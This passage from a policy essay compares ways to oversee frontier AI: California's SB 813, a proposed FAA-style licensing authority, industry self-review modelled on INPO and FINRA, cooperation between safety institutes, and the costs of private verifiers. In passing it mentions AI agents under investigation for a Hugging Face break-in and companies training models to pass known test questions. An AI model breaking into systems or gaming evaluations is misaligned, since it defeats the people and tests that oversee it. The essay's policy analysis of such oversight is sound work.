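California also left out an important part of Hadfield and Clark's design, the requirement that developers take part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill before its final amendments, describes voluntary standards at two levels. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system meets the law's minimum requirements, and verification organisations would check whether it goes substantially further. Because the standards were voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to hire a verifier.

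Industry groups objected anyway. The Business Software Alliance said the laws would add a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission in the earlier bill could understand every industry that uses AI. NetChoice, a technology trade group, made a more basic complaint about the Illinois law in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026): companies face fines of up to $3 million although nobody has agreed on auditing standards or certified any auditors.

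NetChoice has a point about adequacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, agrees in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build. But the point is much weaker for adherence, because an auditor can use existing methods to check whether a test that was supposed to last 200 hours lasted only 120.

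Independence will be expensive, however. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. A small verifier could hardly have paid for those credits. It might also worry that the model would miss the same things as the agents it was analysing.

California may still add compulsory rules. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the state sets the rules and makes developers hire verifiers, it will have something close to a regulatory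 market. Two federal proposals take a similar approach. The House discussion draft would have CAISI license verifiers, and Fathom (2026), the group that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the other, the FRONTIER Act.

### A single licensing authority

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Large models would have to undergo tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the essay at length.

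Amodei's plan is also partly private, because qualified outside testers would do the testing. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators read the unredacted risk report and publish their own review, including their view on whether the company's redactions were justified. It also suggests public or pooled funding.

A single authority that can block releases is the obvious answer to lenient regulators, because companies couldn't seek approval elsewhere. Developers would also know whose decision they had to accept, which is currently unclear in Washington.

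But the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI authority with too few experts would probably come to depend on AI companies in much the same way. Licensing could also protect established companies from smaller competitors, which would find the process harder to afford. Amodei's argument may still be right, but a government should hear it from others too.

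### Why industry review worked for nuclear power

Some people would rather let the industry check itself, as the White House's task force reportedly may. American nuclear power is the most encouraging example. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant roughly every two years. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but power company heads learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can make insurance more expensive.

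Operators had a strong reason to take this seriously, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also rarely competed for the same customers, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mattered as well. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

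In finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) relies less on peer pressure. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine or expel them. Its record is mixed. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors billions of dollars.

| | INPO | FINRA | FMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every operator of a US nuclear power plant | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Six AI developers |
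| Inspects members | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure on a bad member | Poor ratings, dearer insurance, other operators | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No published procedure |
| Government body behind it | NRC, which can close a plant | Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and can overturn its decisions | The AI Office in Europe; none with a similar role in the US |

The FMF has technical knowledge like INPO's, and its members have a little of the same shared interest in preventing each other's accidents, since a disaster caused by one member's model could bring strict rules for all six. But the members compete directly for customers and may gain business from a competitor's embarrassing accident. Antitrust law also limits what they can agree to do about a careless member.

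To work like INPO, the FMF would have to inspect its members, and every major developer would have to join. It would also need a regulator that could stop a company from ignoring it. Even then, the two would differ, because INPO's inspectors have decades of experience with machines that change slowly, while a good test for an AI model can be out of date within a year.

### Cooperation between governments

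The British and American institutes have already shared some of the work. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, for instance, and Kimi K3 this July. A wider network of institutes, which includes the AI Office, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A year later its members removed "Safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the network, which develops common methods and has no power over companies.

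An Oxford policy brief, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, examines how the AI Office and UK AISI could work together. It distinguishes four levels of engagement:

- Collaboration is joint work on one problem, such as testing a model after its release.
- Coordination means adjusting separate work to avoid duplication. The two bodies could agree on who tests which models, for example.
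- Communication covers exchanges of information, such as incident reports, where neither side expects the other to change its plans.
- Separation is for work that each body should do alone because it is too sensitive or because their priorities differ.

The brief suggests that UK AISI could lead on new test methods and the AI Office on building standard tests into regulation. That would make good use of UK AISI's larger staff. But the brief says that tests of unreleased models for national security threats should be done separately, because every extra person who sees the results makes a leak more likely. Cooperation is therefore easiest after release, when it is too late for a reviewer to stop a dangerous model from coming out.

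Uuk reports that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board and that campaigners have asked EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That board monitors risks and coordinates national regulators, but it can't give them orders. A similar body for AI could compare governments' findings and point out risks that none of them was watching, but it would depend on them to act.

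The European Commission also wants a global agreement and is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. It renewed its efforts in November, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress on this would take time.

### Why one body can't simply use another's findings

Drug regulators show that one authority can rely on another's work. The United States and the EU accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories, so a factory doesn't need two inspections for the same purpose. The Oxford brief suggests that the AI Office and UK AISI could similarly recognise each other's test results. If UK AISI broke the biology company's filter after 90 hours, however, several things could stop the AI Office from using that result.

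One is secrecy. UK AISI received the model under an agreement with the company, which may not allow it to pass on the details. Testers also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a company that saw them could train its next model to answer exactly those questions safely. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do too little to protect testers' secrets. The paper looks at cryptography and special hardware as ways to run a test without either side revealing its secrets.

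Involving a regulator makes this problem worse. If the Commission used the British result to justify a fine, the company's lawyers and technical experts could normally read the evidence. UK AISI might then have to choose between helping with the case and keeping its methods secret.

The bodies also look for different dangers. The EU's Code singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 has no category for manipulation, and CAISI concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks. A clean result from CAISI could help the AI Office with the biology filter, but it would not show whether the same model could manipulate voters.

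The same fact can prove different things under different laws. If the company released the model knowing that UK AISI had broken the filter in 90 hours, California's attorney general could cite this as evidence that the company had violated its own framework. The Commission would also want to know how skilled the attackers were and what dangerous information they got.

### Overlaps and gaps

American agencies and UK AISI both test the leading models for hacking ability, and the AI Office could soon do the same. Some repetition is useful, because if two teams independently attack the same filter and only one gets through, the company learns of a weakness that a single test might have missed. Repeated paperwork is less useful. Three American states want incident reports with different deadlines, and writing the same account three times doesn't improve a company's safety.

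The gaps are more serious, and the biggest concerns models that a company uses only internally. UK AISI and CAISI see these models if the company agrees, California gets a summary, and the AI Office may have no authority over them. Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside companies, much as the NRC keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants. The teams could find problems months before they appeared in a Model Report. But the EU would probably first have to change the research exemption or get the companies' consent. The US government might also object to European officials working inside American laboratories.

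Other developers are outside most of the existing arrangements. Leading Chinese companies have not signed the Code or joined the FMF, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI has announced a testing agreement with them. The AI Act still applies if they sell a systemic-risk model in Europe, but many of them release weights that anyone can download. By the time a Western institute tests such a model, users may already have copied it and removed its safeguards. The gaps in America are smaller, but none of the three state laws requires a safety framework from a developer with revenue of $400 million, however large its model.

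Every proposal so far has a reviewer examine one company or one model at a time. Nobody adds up the dangers across them, so the "risk creep" that the FMF described could go unnoticed. An international board might be well suited to keeping a running total, if companies measured the added danger in the same way.

### One threshold and one filter under two proposals

The main proposals would handle the biology company's threshold and filter differently. In the table, a single licensing authority does everything itself. In the alternative, a regulatory market, the company chooses a licensed private verifier and the authority supervises.

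| Task | Licensing authority | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Sets the trigger at a doubling of novices' success and requires 200 hours of attacks | Government sets the largest acceptable increase; the verifier chooses the trial and the hours |
| Documents | Receives the full trial results and attack logs | The verifier receives them and reports to the authority |
| Adequacy | Decides whether 200 hours is enough | The verifier decides; the authority reviews its reasons |
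| Testing | Repeats the trial and attacks the filter | The verifier does both |
| Adherence | Counts the hours in the company's logs | The verifier counts them |
| Enforcement | Refuses a licence to release the model | The verifier refuses approval; the authority blocks the release and can punish a careless verifier |

Suppose the whole review takes 40 staff-weeks. IFP's rate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee is about $8,000 a week over 44 working weeks, so the review would cost the authority about $320,000. If a private verifier charged 50% more, the company would pay $480,000, and the authority might spend another five staff-weeks, or $40,000, checking the verifier's work. Using the verifier would cost about 60% more in total, but the authority would pay only an eighth as much. A government short of money might prefer private verification for that reason alone, although it could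 also charge companies for the authority's work.

The licensing authority could be slower than private verifiers. Two experts, each working 40 hours a week, need two and a half weeks to spend a combined 200 hours attacking a filter. If three companies finished their models at the same time and the authority had only one such team, the third company would wait seven and a half weeks. Three private verifiers could all finish in two and a half weeks. If one official then needed a week to check each report, the last company would get its answer after five and a half weeks, though the first would wait a week longer than under the licensing authority.

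The cost of delay is mostly a reason for the authority to hire more experts. If a model earns $100 million a month, a delay of two and a half weeks postpones about $58 million in sales. A second pair of experts, at $350,000 each, would cost the authority $700,000 a year. Companies should be happy to pay for several pairs, and the authority would then have far less reason to rush a test.

The two systems also fail in different ways. Suppose the authority's team has a 20% chance of missing a weak spot in the filter. Nobody else would be looking for it. A government that wanted the model released would also have only one office to pressure. With private verifiers, there would be more people to persuade, but also more copies of the attack logs to steal.

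The market's biggest weakness is that companies choose their own verifiers. If three verifiers had an 80%, 60% and 30% chance of finding the weak spot, a company that wanted an easy review would hire the third. If the authority assigned verifiers at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, the average chance would be 57%. Random assignment would nearly double the chance of finding the weak spot and cost almost nothing, though the authority's own team would still do better.
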